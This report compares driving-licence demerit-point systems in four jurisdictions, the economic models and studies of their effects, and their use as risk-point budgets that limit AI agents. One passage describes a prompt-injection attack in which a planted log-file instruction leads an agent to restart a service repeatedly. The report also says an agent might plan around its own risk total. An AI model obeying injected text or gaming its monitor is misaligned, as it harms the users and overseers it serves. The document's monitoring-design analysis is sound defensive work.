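# Driving licence demerit points as a precedent for AI agent risk-point budgets

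## How driving licence points and agent risk-point budgets work

A driving licence points system keeps a running total of demerit points for a driver's traffic offences. The licensing authority adds points for each proven offence, with more for more serious offences. Points expire after a while, and a driver whose total reaches a set threshold loses the licence for a time. Some countries instead give each driver a starting balance of points and deduct from it. Unlike fines, points add up across offences, so a driver can lose the licence for a fourth minor speeding offence after paying only a fine for each of the first three.

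Some software designers now propose a similar points account for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to send messages, change files, make payments or take other actions with little step-by-step direction. Each action would add risk points to a total, and a high total would restrict what the agent may do alone. Licensing authorities have decades of experience with driving licence points, but how much of it applies to software depends on how similarly the two systems work.

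### The parts of a points system

The table shows how much the designs of the four systems vary. Its figures are for experienced drivers, because all four places have stricter rules for new drivers. The British figures come from the government guides *Driving disqualifications* and *Penalty points (endorsements)*. Spain's come from *Veinte años del permiso por puntos*, a review published in July 2026 by DGT, the country's traffic directorate. Quebec's come from *Demerit Points*, a guide by SAAQ, the public body that licenses and insures drivers there. Germany's come from Verkehrslexikon's online copy of the Road Traffic Act.

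| | Great Britain | Spain | Quebec | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points per offence | 1 to 11, added | 2 to 6, deducted | by severity, added | 1 to 3, added |
| Licence lost at | 12 within 3 years | 0, from a credit of 12 (15 at most) | 15, from age 25 | 8 |
| Expiry | 3 years for the count | full credit of 12 back after 2 clean years | 2 years from conviction | 2.5, 5 or 10 years, by weight |
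| After the loss | usually a 6-month ban, then a new licence application and sometimes a new test | compulsory course, then a credit of 8 | 3, 6 or 12 months, then a reinstatement test | at least 6 months, then usually an expert report on fitness |

Each system lists offences and assigns points to each. On the British list, passing a red light carries 3 points, driving uninsured 6 to 8, failing to stop after an accident 5 to 10, and dangerous driving 3 to 11. Where there is a range, the court chooses a number to fit the case. Someone who helps another person commit one of these offences gets the same points. Germany's scale is much coarser. According to KBA's *Driver Fitness Assessment System*, a guide from the federal office that keeps the register, a regulatory offence brings one point if it impairs road safety and two if the impairment is especially serious. A traffic crime brings two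 points, or three if the driver also loses their licence for it.

Lawmakers also have to decide how to count several offences committed within a short time. In Germany, if a single act breaks several rules, only the heaviest offence counts. Spain limits the loss to 8 points a day, so a driver with a full credit of points normally can't lose the licence in one day. However, the limit doesn't apply if certain very serious offences are involved, and the driver then loses the full total of points, according to the motor club RACVN (2022). Quebec's rules can be harsher still, since one conviction for excessive speeding can bring more than 30 points, twice the adult threshold.

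These weights apply only after someone catches the driver and a court or authority confirms the offence. In Quebec the conviction dates from when the driver pays the fine or a court gives judgment, and the court then has up to 30 days to notify the SAAQ. German points date from the day of the offence, but only if a final ruling follows. In Spain town halls issue many of the penalties, and more town halls report theirs to the DGT now than when the system began. A driver's total therefore reflects only offences that someone detected, proved and reported. Each year since 2016, between 3.7 and 4.1 per cent of Spanish drivers have lost points. Speed cameras identify the car but not the driver, so British law makes failing to say who was driving a separate offence, which carries 6 points, twice the minimum for speeding.

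Authorities usually warn drivers before their points reach the threshold. The SAAQ writes to an adult driver at 7 points, stating how many more will bring revocation. In Germany, the authority must send a written admonition at 4 or 5 points and a written warning at 6 or 7. If convictions come in quick succession and the total passes 8 before a letter has gone out, the authority must first send the missing letter and cut the total, to 5 after a late admonition or to 7 after a late warning. This rule makes sense only if the letters are meant to give drivers a chance to change.

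Few drivers lose all their points. In Spain, more than 90 per cent held 12 points or more in 2024. Ministerio del Interior (2026), a press release for the system's twentieth anniversary, gives the share with the full 15 points as about 73 per cent, while the DGT's review of the same date gives about 43 per cent. Neither document explains the difference. The ministry counts more than 353,000 drivers who have lost their licence by running out of points since 2006, with a peak of 39,505 in 2019.

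The two main kinds of expiry rule are the rolling window and clean-period cancellation. Quebec uses a rolling window, in which each point lapses a fixed time after the event that led to it, whatever the driver has done since. Britain's three-year count works in much the same way, although the entry stays on the driving record for 4 or 11 years. Spain uses clean-period cancellation, in which drivers regain their whole initial credit at once after two years without a new points penalty, and time alone restores nothing before then. The Ministerio de Hacienda lists the move to a single two-year period among the main changes in the 2021 reform of the Spanish law.

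Germany switched from a mixture of the two kinds to a plain rolling window. Before May 2014, a new offence could keep older entries on the register for longer. Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Vierten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer Gesetze* (2013), the government bill behind the reform, described the old rules as complicated and hard to follow, and proposed fixed periods instead. A new offence no longer extends the life of an earlier one, according to a leaflet for residents from Rheinisch-Bergischer Kreis, a district near Cologne. The length of the window now depends on the number of points an offence carries. FIM-Portal's *Eigenauskunft aus dem Fahreignungsregister Erteilung*, an official description of how drivers can request their own record, gives two and a half years for one point, five years for two and ten years for three. By law, the authority must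 use the total from the day of the latest offence, so a driver gains nothing by dragging out the case until old points lapse.

Redemption means removing points through a course, a test or a payment, rather than through time alone. A German driver with one to five points can remove one point by taking a voluntary seminar, but only once in five years. After the warning at six points, the seminar is still available but removes no points. Spain lets drivers recover more points, though its sources give different figures. The DGT's review says a re-education course restores up to 4 points every two years, while CNAE, the driving schools' confederation, says up to 6. Professional drivers in Spain may take the course every year because they spend more time on the road. Spanish drivers can also raise their balance above 12 points, to a maximum of 15, through clean years or a voluntary safe-driving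 course. The British and Quebec guides describe no comparable way to work points off.

A driver who reaches the threshold loses the licence, and most systems lengthen the loss for drivers who reach it again. In Great Britain, a second disqualification within three years can last 12 months and a third two years. Quebec makes a narrow exception for a driver facing a first revocation in two years, who may get a restricted licence by showing a judge that driving is essential to their main job. Another penalty will suspend that restricted licence, according to another SAAQ leaflet. The same leaflet shows that points cost drivers money well below the threshold, because they determine the insurance contribution due when the licence is renewed.

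A ban stops a person from driving only if the person obeys it. Britain gives 6 points for driving while disqualified, and Quebec impounds the car for 30 days and adds a fine of $600 to $2,000. Getting the licence back usually takes more than waiting. Spanish drivers who have used up their credit must complete a course, part of which instructors fit to the individual's pattern of offences (DGT, 2024). Germany deletes the old points when it issues a new licence, so the returning driver starts from zero. A returning Spanish driver starts with 8 points instead of 12.

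### Origin and spread

American states were the first to score drivers' records in this way, around the middle of the twentieth century. In Europe, by the DGT's account, Germany was first in 1974 and France followed in 1992 with the credit model. Points systems spread mostly after 2000. Italy introduced a 20-point credit in 2003, Spain started its system on 1 July 2006 and Portugal followed in 2016. Ireland, Croatia and the Czech Republic also adopted systems in this period. Twenty-three European countries now have some form of points system. Governments openly copied one another. Spanish officials, for example, began in 2004 by comparing existing European systems and drew most on the French one.

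Published comparisons of these systems go out of date quickly because governments keep changing the rules. Germany's 2014 reform lowered the threshold from 18 points to 8, so tables that still list 18 are outdated. The reform also converted every existing total to the new scale. For example, one driver whose case later reached the federal administrative court had his 12 old points converted to 5 new ones (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2017).

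### How points could make roads safer

Points could reduce crashes by three routes, and official documents appeal to all of them without always keeping them apart.

One way points can reduce offending is deterrence, in which people offend less because they fear the sanction. Deterrence is general if it affects everyone on the road and specific if it affects those already punished. According to nidirect, the Northern Ireland government website, points there are meant to deter drivers from unsafe practices, and a growing total warns them that disqualification is near. Deterrence works only if drivers know the rules, think they may be caught and care about keeping their licence.

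Selection with incapacitation requires none of that. Selection means using the point total to tell riskier drivers from safer ones. Incapacitation means preventing harm by taking away a risky person's ability to act, whatever that person thinks of the sanction. The German Act takes this approach. Its stated purpose is protection from the dangers that repeat offenders pose, and it treats anyone with eight points as unfit to drive. This approach works only if the total correctly identifies the riskier drivers and they then stay off the road.

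Correction changes how someone drives through information or teaching rather than fear. The KBA says that its points system lets citizens monitor the extent of their own misconduct and correct it in time, and that the seminar helps them recognise faults in their attitude to traffic. A warning letter could work by correction or by deterrence, and an observer cannot tell which. A fall in crashes after a country introduces points therefore does not show which of the two produced it. If the fall depends on drivers' fear of losing their licence, it is of little use to anyone designing a system for something that has no such fear.

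### Risk-point budgets for AI agents

A risk point is a unit charged to an AI agent for an action, in proportion to the action's estimated risk. The agent's risk-point budget is the total it may hold before its freedom to act shrinks. Suppose the agent has taken actions with weights $w_1, w_2, \dots, w_n$, and let $d_i$ be the share of the $i$-th weight that has not yet expired. The current total is

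$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i w_i ,$$

and the agent may take a further action of weight $w$ alone only if $R + w \le B$, where $B$ is the budget. Above $B$ the system might ask a person for approval, or withdraw some tools. Under a rolling window $d_i$ stays at 1 until the window closes and then drops to 0. Under exponential decay, which licensing authorities in the four places above do not use, every point loses a fixed share of its value per unit of time.

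The budget addresses a gap in ordinary access control, the part of a computer system that decides who may do what. Access control checks each request separately. If a company lets its agent make transfers of up to $200, the agent can make fifty $200 transfers and move $10,000 out of the account without breaking a rule. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an attack that exploits this gap. The attacker plants an instruction in a log file that the agent will read, a technique known as indirect prompt injection, and the instruction leads the agent to restart a service. The agent has permission to do this, and one restart does little harm, but repeated restarts keep the service down.

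Du and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Perplexity, argue that traditional access control tolerated the risk of giving people broad permissions because most users act in good faith, audits and real-world consequences deter the rest, and nobody works very fast. Agents act at machine speed, are not themselves deterred by consequences, and may do permitted things that a person would rarely do. Du and colleagues propose quantitative risk-based access control, in which the system estimates the risk of each access, keeps a cumulative total, and decides each request by comparing that total with a threshold it sets for the task or entity.

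They trace the idea to "Horizontal Integration: Broader Access Models for Realizing Information Dominance", a December 2004 report by JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the US government. The report called the existing system of classification and clearances "broken", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2004). That system gave each document a level according to the damage that disclosure could do. JASON wanted officials to assess each transaction instead, by the chance that this particular act of access would go wrong. In an example quoted by the Washington Times (2004), the report said that showing a cleared person a classified page once on a secure terminal ("soft access") is less risky than giving that person a paper copy ("hard access"). The same document can therefore carry different risks depending on what someone does with it. Giving a weight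 to each action, rather than to each tool or file, follows the same reasoning.

Later researchers mostly worked on estimating the risk of single accesses, and few organisations adopted the scheme. Du and colleagues suspect that conventional permissions were good enough while the users were human. Their own system, RATION, has only some features of a points budget. It keeps separate counts of tool calls, of calls that change data or contact third parties, and of tokens (the units of text a model processes), and compares each count with its own threshold. By default, the threshold is the 95th percentile of harmless past runs of similar tasks. Every call of a given kind counts the same, without the graded weights of the British list, and the counts cover a single task.

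### Which parts carry over

Agent risk-point budgets can use a running total and a threshold in almost the same way as driving licence systems. They can also have graded steps like Germany's, starting with a notice, then requiring human approval, and finally removing tools. Both systems need a list of point values, but legislatures set and publish the points for traffic offences, whereas somebody has to estimate the risk of an agent's actions, perhaps with another AI model. RATION already uses a language model to classify tools by whether they can change data.

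RATION's monitor intercepts every tool call before it takes effect, while police and cameras detect only a small and uneven sample of what drivers do. An agent's point total can therefore reflect all of its conduct, at least for actions taken through monitored tools.

A basic agent budget has no equivalent of a conviction, which is probably its deepest difference from a licence system. Drivers get points for breaking rules, so someone who drives 100,000 kilometres lawfully has none. An agent gets points for permitted actions, before any harm has occurred, based on an estimate of their risk. Its total therefore grows with how much it does, and a careful agent with a heavy workload could reach the threshold before a careless one with little to do. Licence systems do not have this problem in the same form, though drivers who cover more distance have more chances to offend.

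Suspension is easier to enforce on an agent than on a driver. A disqualified driver can still start a car, but an agent whose credentials no longer work cannot make a payment unless it has another route. Reinstatement could take the form of a new test or a human review. Redemption is harder to translate, because a course aims to change a person's attitude and habits. The nearest equivalent would be for the operator to change the agent's instructions or training, and it would then be reasonable to ask whether the old points still describe the same agent. Licensing authorities rarely face that question, since a driver remains one person with one record. Operators can copy an agent, restart it or replace its underlying model, so a budget needs a rule for which agents inherit the points.

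Of the routes to safety, incapacitation carries over to agents most directly because it never depended on what the driver thought. Selection might also carry over, if the total distinguishes risky agents from safe ones. Deterrence in the human sense doesn't carry over if Du and colleagues are right about agents, although an agent that can read its own total may still plan around it. Correction has a rough analogue in RATION. When a count passes its threshold, the monitor holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider, much as a licensing office sends a letter. The monitor then raises that threshold by half so that it doesn't interrupt the agent again at the same level of activity. A British court, by contrast, gets stricter and doubles the ban at a driver's second disqualification.

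## What economic models predict as points build up and expire

Economists who model points systems assume that drivers weigh the effort of driving carefully against the risk of losing their licence. They then work out how much care a driver would take at each points total, and how that changes as old points near expiry.

### Normal and reckless drivers

The model in *Point-record driving licence and road safety* (Bourgeon and Picard, 2007) has two groups of drivers. Normal drivers respond to incentives, so they take care if offending would leave them worse off than taking care. Reckless drivers do not respond to incentives, so the state can only keep them off the road. Drivers choose between two levels of care. A driver who loses the licence cannot drive for a period and then starts again with no points.

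Fines alone would make normal drivers careful if courts could set them high enough, but *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving* (Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues, 2011) gives several reasons why they can't. Some offenders have too little money to pay, many more would find ways to escape a very large fine, and people think it unfair that a rich, reckless driver could pay and keep driving. A suspension takes away the right to drive instead of money, and it also takes reckless drivers off the road. Fines still add to the incentive for normal drivers, and in Bourgeon and Picard's model the best fine is a flat one at the highest permitted level.

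Bourgeon and Picard also ask whether drivers should be able to redeem points, which in this literature includes having them expire through time alone. If points were never removed, even a fairly careful driver would eventually lose the licence. Pinquet and colleagues found that the average driver in Quebec collected 0.169 convictions a year between 1985 and 1996. At that rate, a driver would reach a limit of six offences in about 35 years.

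Wiping the record after a clean period also helps to distinguish normal drivers from reckless ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a normal driver collects 0.15 convictions a year and a reckless one 2, and that convictions are independent of each other. The normal driver then has a 74 per cent chance of going two years without a conviction, while the reckless driver has a 2 per cent chance. The rule clears most normal drivers who have had bad luck and hardly any reckless ones.

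Similar reasoning applies to newcomers, about whom the authority knows nothing yet. A lower limit during a probationary period removes a reckless newcomer after fewer offences, but it also suspends some normal drivers who were unlucky early on. Bourgeon and Picard also consider, in *Point-record driving licence and road safety*, withdrawing the licence at once for very serious offences. The case for this is strongest where normal drivers almost never commit the offence, because the authority can then learn nearly as much from a single instance as from a long record.

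### Why care should grow with the total

Pinquet and colleagues replace the two levels of care with a continuous scale. In the simplest version of their model, each offence brings one point, points never expire, and the driver loses the licence at $N$ points. Being able to drive is worth $d$ per year. The driver gives up $e$ per year to take care, partly in time, because speeding and running red lights get people to their destination sooner (Chandler, 2012, *Assessing the Impact of Deterrence on Road Safety*). More care lowers the yearly rate of convicted offences, $\lambda(e)$, but each further unit lowers it by less. The driver also discounts the future at a yearly rate $r$, so a distant ban matters less than an imminent one.

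Let $u_n$ be the money value of all future driving to someone who now has $n$ points. One more offence would reduce that value to $u_{n+1}$, so the offence costs the driver $\Delta_n = u_n - u_{n+1}$. The driver picks the level of care that minimises the cost of the care plus the expected loss from offences, which gives

$$r\,u_n = d - \min_{e \ge 0}\left[\,e + \lambda(e)\,\Delta_n\,\right].$$

This is a Bellman equation, which values a situation by what it yields now and by the value of the situations that may follow. The left side is the yearly return on the driver's current position. The right side is the yearly benefit of driving minus the burden of care and risk, using the least burdensome mix of the two.

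The main result is that a driver with more points has more to lose from the next offence and takes more care to avoid it. This follows from rearranging the equation, which shows that the minimised cost in the brackets equals $d - r u_n$. Each extra point leaves the driver worse off, so $u_n$ falls as $n$ grows and the minimised cost rises. Only $\Delta_n$ in the brackets depends on $n$, so it must rise too. At low totals the loss may be too small to justify any effort, and the driver then ignores the system until more points have built up.

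The equation also requires a value for a driver who reaches $N$ points. If the ban lasts for a time $D$, this value is $u_0$ discounted over $D$, because the driver returns with a clean record. A longer ban lowers this value, so drivers have more to lose from an offence at every point total, including zero.

Care rises more steeply with each point when the driver is more impatient. Pinquet and colleagues show that each point increases the loss from an offence by a proportion of at least $r/\lambda$, where $r$ is the driver's discount rate and $\lambda$ is their current offence rate. With a discount rate of 3 per cent and 0.15 offences a year, the increase is at least 20 per cent per point. With a discount rate close to zero, it almost disappears. If points never expire, each offence moves the ban one step closer whenever it happens, so a perfectly patient driver would take the same care at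 every total.

Chandler reads Bourgeon and Picard's model as assuming that drivers behave the same whatever their points total, but Dionne, Michaud and Pinquet (2012), in *A Review of Recent Theoretical and Empirical Analyses of Asymmetric Information*, say that both models show care increasing with the total. A model with two levels of care can produce either pattern. If the threat of a ban is strong enough at zero points, the driver takes care at every total. Otherwise, the driver may start taking care at some higher total.

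A flat fine adds the same amount to the penalty for every offence, so the penalty still rises with the driver's point total. A scale of charges with wide steps can break this pattern. From December 1992, Quebec charged drivers an extra insurance premium based on the points they had accumulated over the previous two years. The premium was 50 Canadian dollars for up to 3 points, 100 for 4 to 7, 174 for 8 to 11, and more for higher totals. About nine in ten offences carried 2 or 3 points.

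Pinquet and colleagues calculated how much one more offence would add, on average, to a premium that was about to fall due. It would add 2.32 dollars for a driver with no points, 47.65 dollars for one with 2 points, and only 3.43 dollars for one with 4 points. The driver with 4 points was already on the second step and would need an offence worth at least 4 more points to reach the third, so this driver had a much weaker incentive to avoid an offence than the driver with 2 points. The SAAQ changed the scale in 2008 so that the premium rises from the first point.

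The model also has only one kind of offence, while real systems cover many. In *The Costs of Avoiding Accidents*, Benedettini and Nicita treat points as a budget that drivers spend on the offences they find most rewarding. In Italy, going without a seat belt and exceeding the speed limit by 10 to 40 km/h each carried a 5-point penalty. A driver who started wearing a belt had 5 more points available. The driver could keep them as protection against suspension or use them to speed, with the same risk of suspension as before but more danger to pedestrians. Benedettini and Nicita call this a substitution effect. The harm it does depends on how many points each offence carries. If points were exactly proportional to danger, swapping one offence for another would leave the total danger unchanged.

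### How care changes as offences age

When points can expire, a driver's position depends on the age of each offence as well as the total. Under a rolling window like Quebec's, waiting improves both the driver's present position and the position the driver would be in after another offence. Pinquet and colleagues argue that waiting helps more in the second, worse position, so the gap between the two narrows over time. That gap is the driver's incentive to take care, so care should rise sharply after each offence and then gradually fall.

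They illustrate this with a driver who commits two offences a year apart under a two-year window. Care starts at its minimum, jumps at the first offence, declines for a year and peaks at the second. When the first offence lapses, the driver has one year-old offence on record, just as they did immediately before the second offence, so care is back at the level it had then. It returns to the minimum when the second offence lapses.

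Pinquet and colleagues formally prove only that care does not jump when an offence expires. Just before expiry, the old offence is about to be removed whether or not the driver offends again, so its removal barely changes the consequences of a new offence. If care rises at each offence and never drops suddenly at an expiry, it has to fall in between.

However, the proof does not cover drivers who are one offence away from a ban. They would lose their licence for an offence committed the day before points expire, but not for the same offence a day later. They should therefore become abruptly less careful on the expiry date. Few drivers are in this position, but the exception still matters because they face the greatest threat of suspension.

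Clean-period cancellation produces almost the opposite pattern. Dionne and colleagues analysed the version used in several European countries. A new offence restarts the waiting period, so it leaves the driver equally badly off however long they have already waited. Because the driver's current position improves each month as the clearing date approaches, they have more and more to lose from an offence, and their care should rise steadily until that date. It then drops to the minimum, because the driver has no points left to clear.

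A further offence can even make such a driver less careful. If it comes soon after the previous one, the driver takes more care, because the point total has grown and little waiting time has been lost. If it comes after 23 of the 24 clean months needed for the points to expire, the driver may take less care, because the main reason for being careful was that the points were about to expire.

None of these models covers exponential decay, but the reasoning extends to it fairly easily. If every point fades at the same rate, the current total fully describes the driver's position. As long as a higher total gives the driver more to lose from the next offence, care should fall smoothly as the total fades, because there is no expiry date to cause an abrupt drop.

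### One record under three expiry rules

Suppose a driver earns 4 points in each of months 0, 11 and 25, and loses the licence at 12 points. The table compares how three rules treat this record: a two-year rolling window, clean-period cancellation after two years, and exponential decay, which halves each point's value every 12 months. In the last column, the third offence occurs in month 23 instead.

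| Expiry rule | Total just before month 25 | Total after the third offence in month 25 | Total if the third offence falls in month 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling window | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Clean-period cancellation | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Exponential decay | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.1 |

Under the rolling window, the first 4 points lapse in month 24, so the driver has 8 points after the third offence and keeps the licence. Under clean-period cancellation, no points have lapsed because the longest gap between offences is only 14 months, so the driver loses the licence. Under exponential decay, the first offence counts for only 0.9 points by then and the second for 1.8, so the new 4 points bring the total to 6.7.

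If the third offence happens two months earlier, the outcome changes only under the rolling window, where the total rises from 8 to 12 points and the driver loses the licence despite being hardly more dangerous. Under decay, the total rises by less than half a point.

Because points expire all at once at the end of the rolling window, drivers can also gain by delaying a conviction if the clock runs from the conviction date, as it does in Quebec but not in Germany. A driver caught in month 23 could try to delay the conviction until month 25, and Chandler found that drivers facing revocation took three to four months longer on average to be convicted.

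Exponential decay would need a lower threshold to be as strict as the rolling window. With a one-year half-life, a driver who earns 4 points every 12 months approaches a total of 8 and never reaches 12. To reach 12, the driver would have to commit a 4-point offence about every seven months. Under the rolling window, any three such offences within two years are enough.

Points lasted from six months to five years in the European systems covered by *The BestPoint Handbook* (van Schagen and Machata, 2012), a guide to good practice from an EU-funded project. Seven countries used fixed lifetimes, and eight extended them if the driver offended again. The handbook recommends at least one year, because police catch so few offences that a shorter period would often pass without a second detection. It also recommends longer lifetimes for more serious or more frequent offences, but warns that this makes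 a system harder to explain.

Van Schagen and Machata suggest a simpler alternative, which is to take a fixed number of points off every record once a year. A 4-point offence then stays on the record longer than a 2-point one. If the authority took off 2 points in month 12 and another 2 in month 24, the driver in the table would have 8 points after an offence in month 25, or 10 after one in month 23. The timing would still matter, but less than under the rolling window.

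### How many points an average driver holds

A threshold is strict or lenient only in relation to the totals that drivers normally hold. Under a rolling window the average is easy to derive. Suppose a driver commits $\lambda$ offences a year, each worth $w$ points on average, and each point lasts $L$ years. At any moment the record contains the points earned during the last $L$ years and nothing else. The average standing total is therefore

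$$\bar{R} = \lambda \, w \, L .$$

Pinquet and colleagues report that drivers in Quebec average 0.169 convicted offences a year and 2.4 points per offence, and that points last two years. Multiplying these figures predicts an average total of about 0.8 points, against a threshold of 15. The actual totals in their sample also average about 0.8, so the formula works well here.

An average driver would almost never lose their licence through bad luck. Reaching 15 points takes about six offences within two years, and the average driver commits 0.34 in that time. If offences were independent and everyone committed them at the average rate, the chance of six or more in two years would be about 1.5 in a million. Yet Pinquet and colleagues report that about 0.1 per cent of drivers had collected 15 points or more since their last two-yearly premium date, which is hundreds of times as many. Suspensions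 must therefore fall mostly on drivers who offend far more often than average. A driver would need to commit nearly three offences a year, around seventeen times the average rate, to have an even chance of reaching six in two years.

The formula also shows why a change in enforcement changes how strict a points system is. If police detect twice as many offences, $\lambda$ doubles and so does the average total, even if nobody drives differently. In France, according to Dionne and colleagues, more traffic control led to many more suspensions, and in 2011 the government responded by shortening the time drivers must go without an offence to recover points. The period fell from three years to two for severe offences and from one year to six months for lesser ones. A driver who loses a single point must still wait six months to recover it, according to Service-Public's official guide, *Recovery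 of driving license points*.

The other expiry rules need a different value for $L$. Under exponential decay with half-life $h$, $L$ is $h/\ln 2$, or about 1.44 half-lives, because a decaying point counts for as much over its life as a full point that lasts that long. A half-life of 1.39 years therefore gives the same average total as a two-year window.

Under clean-period cancellation, how long a point lasts depends on how often the driver offends, because each new offence delays the expiry of earlier points. Suppose offences occur independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year, each adds $w$ points, and the clean period is $T$ years. Ignoring suspensions, the driver's average total is then $w(e^{\lambda T} - 1)$.

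Replacing a rolling window with clean-period cancellation of the same length would raise the average Quebec driver's standing total only slightly, from 0.8 points to just under 1. For a driver with one conviction a year, the average would rise from 4.8 to 15.3. Clean-period cancellation therefore separates frequent offenders from occasional ones much more sharply. This helps with selection, provided that frequent offending reflects dangerous driving and not just a lot of driving.

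### Why totals need a measure of exposure

Someone who drives ten times as far as average, with the same care per kilometre, has roughly ten times as many chances to get points. In Quebec, such a driver would hold about 8 points on average instead of 0.8, and their chance of six or more offences in two years would rise from 1.5 in a million to about one in eight. A threshold that an average driver almost never reaches by bad luck would therefore regularly suspend professional drivers who are no less careful.

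Van Schagen and Machata write that professional drivers' exposure is up to ten times the average. Some countries therefore give them shorter bans or shorter lifetimes for points, and Italy keeps a separate record for offences committed at work. The handbook nevertheless advises against concessions, because professional drivers should be very experienced and because they carry passengers or dangerous goods or drive heavy vehicles that do more harm in a crash.

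This is reasonable if the aim is to limit the total danger one person creates, since driving ten times as far at the same standard creates about ten times the danger. But if the authority wants to know who drives carelessly, it has to compare each driver's point total with the distance they drive.

The problem is larger for AI agents because they do so much more than drivers. Take an illustrative agent that performs 2,000 actions a day, of which 0.1 per cent earn one risk point each, under a 30-day rolling window. Its average standing total is

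$$2{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 1 \times 30 = 60 .$$

With Quebec's threshold of 15, the agent would run out of budget in about a week of ordinary work. Raising the threshold to 60, the average total, would not help much. If the points arrive independently, the total will usually fluctuate between about 45 and 75, so the threshold would restrict the agent roughly half the time even if its conduct did not change.

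A second agent that performs 500 actions a day, 0.3 per cent of which earn a point, would hold 45 points on average. That is fewer than the first agent holds, although each of the second agent's actions is three times as likely to earn a point. Ranking the two by total points would wrongly identify the first agent as the more careless. Points per thousand actions would give the right order, at 1 for the first agent and 3 for the second.

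A rate also has weaknesses. An agent could lower its rate by adding harmless actions to its work, without becoming any safer. If an agent with an acceptable rate does ten times as much as before, the expected harm also grows tenfold, but the rate stays the same. Whoever sets a threshold on either the total or the rate needs to state how much activity it assumes.

High activity also affects which expiry rules are workable. The first agent earns two points a day on average. If its total cleared only after 30 days without a point, its chance of clearing in any given 30 days would be $e^{-60}$, or practically zero. This kind of clean-period cancellation suits drivers because most go years between convictions. Exponential decay doesn't require a clean period, and a half-life of about 21 days would give this agent the same average of 60 points as the 30-day window.

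### What the deterrence models assume

The prediction that care rises with the total applies to an actor that knows its total, looks ahead and values keeping its licence. Drivers may not know where they stand. Pinquet and colleagues note that Quebec's authority sends warning letters but does not tell drivers when old points lapse. A driver who has lost count can't adjust to an expiry date as the model predicts. A designer can give an agent some of this information directly, but the agent would still need a reason to care. Du and colleagues, for example, use a monitor that reports to the agent which explicit limit it has broken.

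Deterrence in the models also depends on drivers' foresight. If a driver discounts the future at 50 per cent a year and commits 0.15 offences a year, the expected loss from an offence more than quadruples with each point. The threat of a ban is then negligible until the last offence or two before it, so a system with a high threshold would have little effect for most of the driver's career.

In the model, a banned driver stops driving until the ban ends, losing the full value $d$. A driver who expects to keep driving during a ban would lose much less, and so has less reason to be careful beforehand. Van Schagen and Machata cite an estimate that up to 30 per cent of drivers sentenced for alcohol offences continue driving after losing their licence.

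The models also assume that drivers respond only to the consequences of a point total, however the authority presents it. The Bellman equation therefore treats a driver who has collected 4 points out of 12 the same as one who has 8 left from a credit of 12. Psychologists have found that people try harder to avoid a loss than to secure an equal gain, so van Schagen and Machata suggest that deducting points might deter drivers more than adding them. However, they found no clear evidence that the direction of counting makes a difference.

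## Studies of countries before and after they introduced points

Road deaths and injuries usually fall soon after a country introduces points. Montag (2013), in *A Radical Change in Traffic Law*, compared more than a dozen evaluations. Most reported falls of 20 to 30 per cent, but their findings differed on what happened after the first six months. It is hard to tell how much of the early fall the points caused, because governments often raise fines, step up policing or run publicity campaigns at the same time.

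### Average effects across countries

*Driving licenses based on points systems* (Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño, 2012) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies into a weighted average. Of almost fifty studies found, it includes 26, from 11 countries, that tried to separate the effect of points from other influences. On average, accidents, deaths and injuries fell by 15 to 20 per cent. Offences and risky driving fell by about 30 per cent, and hospital admissions and operations after crashes by more than 50 per cent. Only 50 of the 70 pooled estimates are for the size of the effect, and the other 20 are for how long it lasted.

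The hospital figure is the least reliable of these. It comes from five studies, four of them Irish, and some counted very few patients. In one, admissions fell to 17 from an average of 33 in earlier years. The studies of behaviour measured quite different things. One Californian result of 14.9 per cent refers to an improvement in identifying drivers who have crashes, not to a fall in offending.

The averaging method also favours studies that found improvements. Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño averaged the logarithms of the percentage reductions. Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, so the average cannot include a study that found no change or a rise in deaths without some adjustment.

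Their results also differ by much more than chance would explain. Differences between studies account for over 99 per cent of the variation in the accident results, so the average is a poor guide to what a particular country should expect. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to print favourable results, may have raised the average further. Two statistical tests found no such bias, but the plots of results against their precision were lopsided, a common sign of it.

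Alonso, Faus and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Point-based License Systems on Road Safety*, also reviewed 26 studies, many of them the same, but could pool the results of only 10. They found about 10 per cent fewer deaths and 9 per cent fewer non-fatal injuries. Their overall figure of 21 per cent also covers traffic tickets and failure to wear a seat belt.

These averages depend heavily on a few estimates. Alonso and colleagues weighted each estimate by its sample size, which gave two estimates from a single Spanish study 68 per cent of the weight for deaths. One of the two is a fall of about 1 per cent. Without that estimate, the same calculation would give 18 per cent fewer deaths instead of 10. Here too, the effects vary very widely. By Alonso and colleagues' method, 80 per cent of true effects on deaths should lie between falls of about 1 and 26 per cent.

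The pool also includes a study that looked at the 62 per cent fall in Spanish road deaths between 2005 and 2014 without allowing for any other cause. Most of the 26 studies date from the 2000s and ten are Spanish, so they are weak evidence about introducing points elsewhere today. The Aleatica Foundation paid for the review and one of the four authors works there, although they declare no conflict of interest. More seriously, the review leaves out the Czech and Emirati evaluations, which are among the least favourable.

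### Whether the effects wear off

Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño estimate that the effect of introducing points lasts about 16 months on average. Others have repeated this figure, including SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, in *How effective are demerit point systems and progressive penalty systems*. To support it, each of the studies behind it would need to have followed the effect until it disappeared, and many did not.

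Spain introduced points on 1 July 2006. For two of the Spanish studies, the meta-analysis lists the effect as lasting 18 months, which is the time between the reform and the end of their data in 2007. A third study's data also ended in 2007, but its effect on deaths is listed as lasting 24 months, half a year longer than the data could show. A fourth, by Aparicio-Izquierdo and colleagues, had data up to 2009 and found that the fall in deaths lasted throughout that period. Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño nevertheless write that no effect lasted more than two years.

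Other entries have different problems. One Italian figure, 24 months, refers to the period before the law took effect, when drivers were already responding to its announcement. Another, 15 months, marks the last time observers in the Veneto region counted seat belts. According to Alonso and colleagues, belt use there had risen from 54 to 83 per cent of drivers after three months and was still stable at 15 months. The shortest duration, two months, comes from an Ontario study that measured individual drivers after a conviction, not the effect of introducing a points system.

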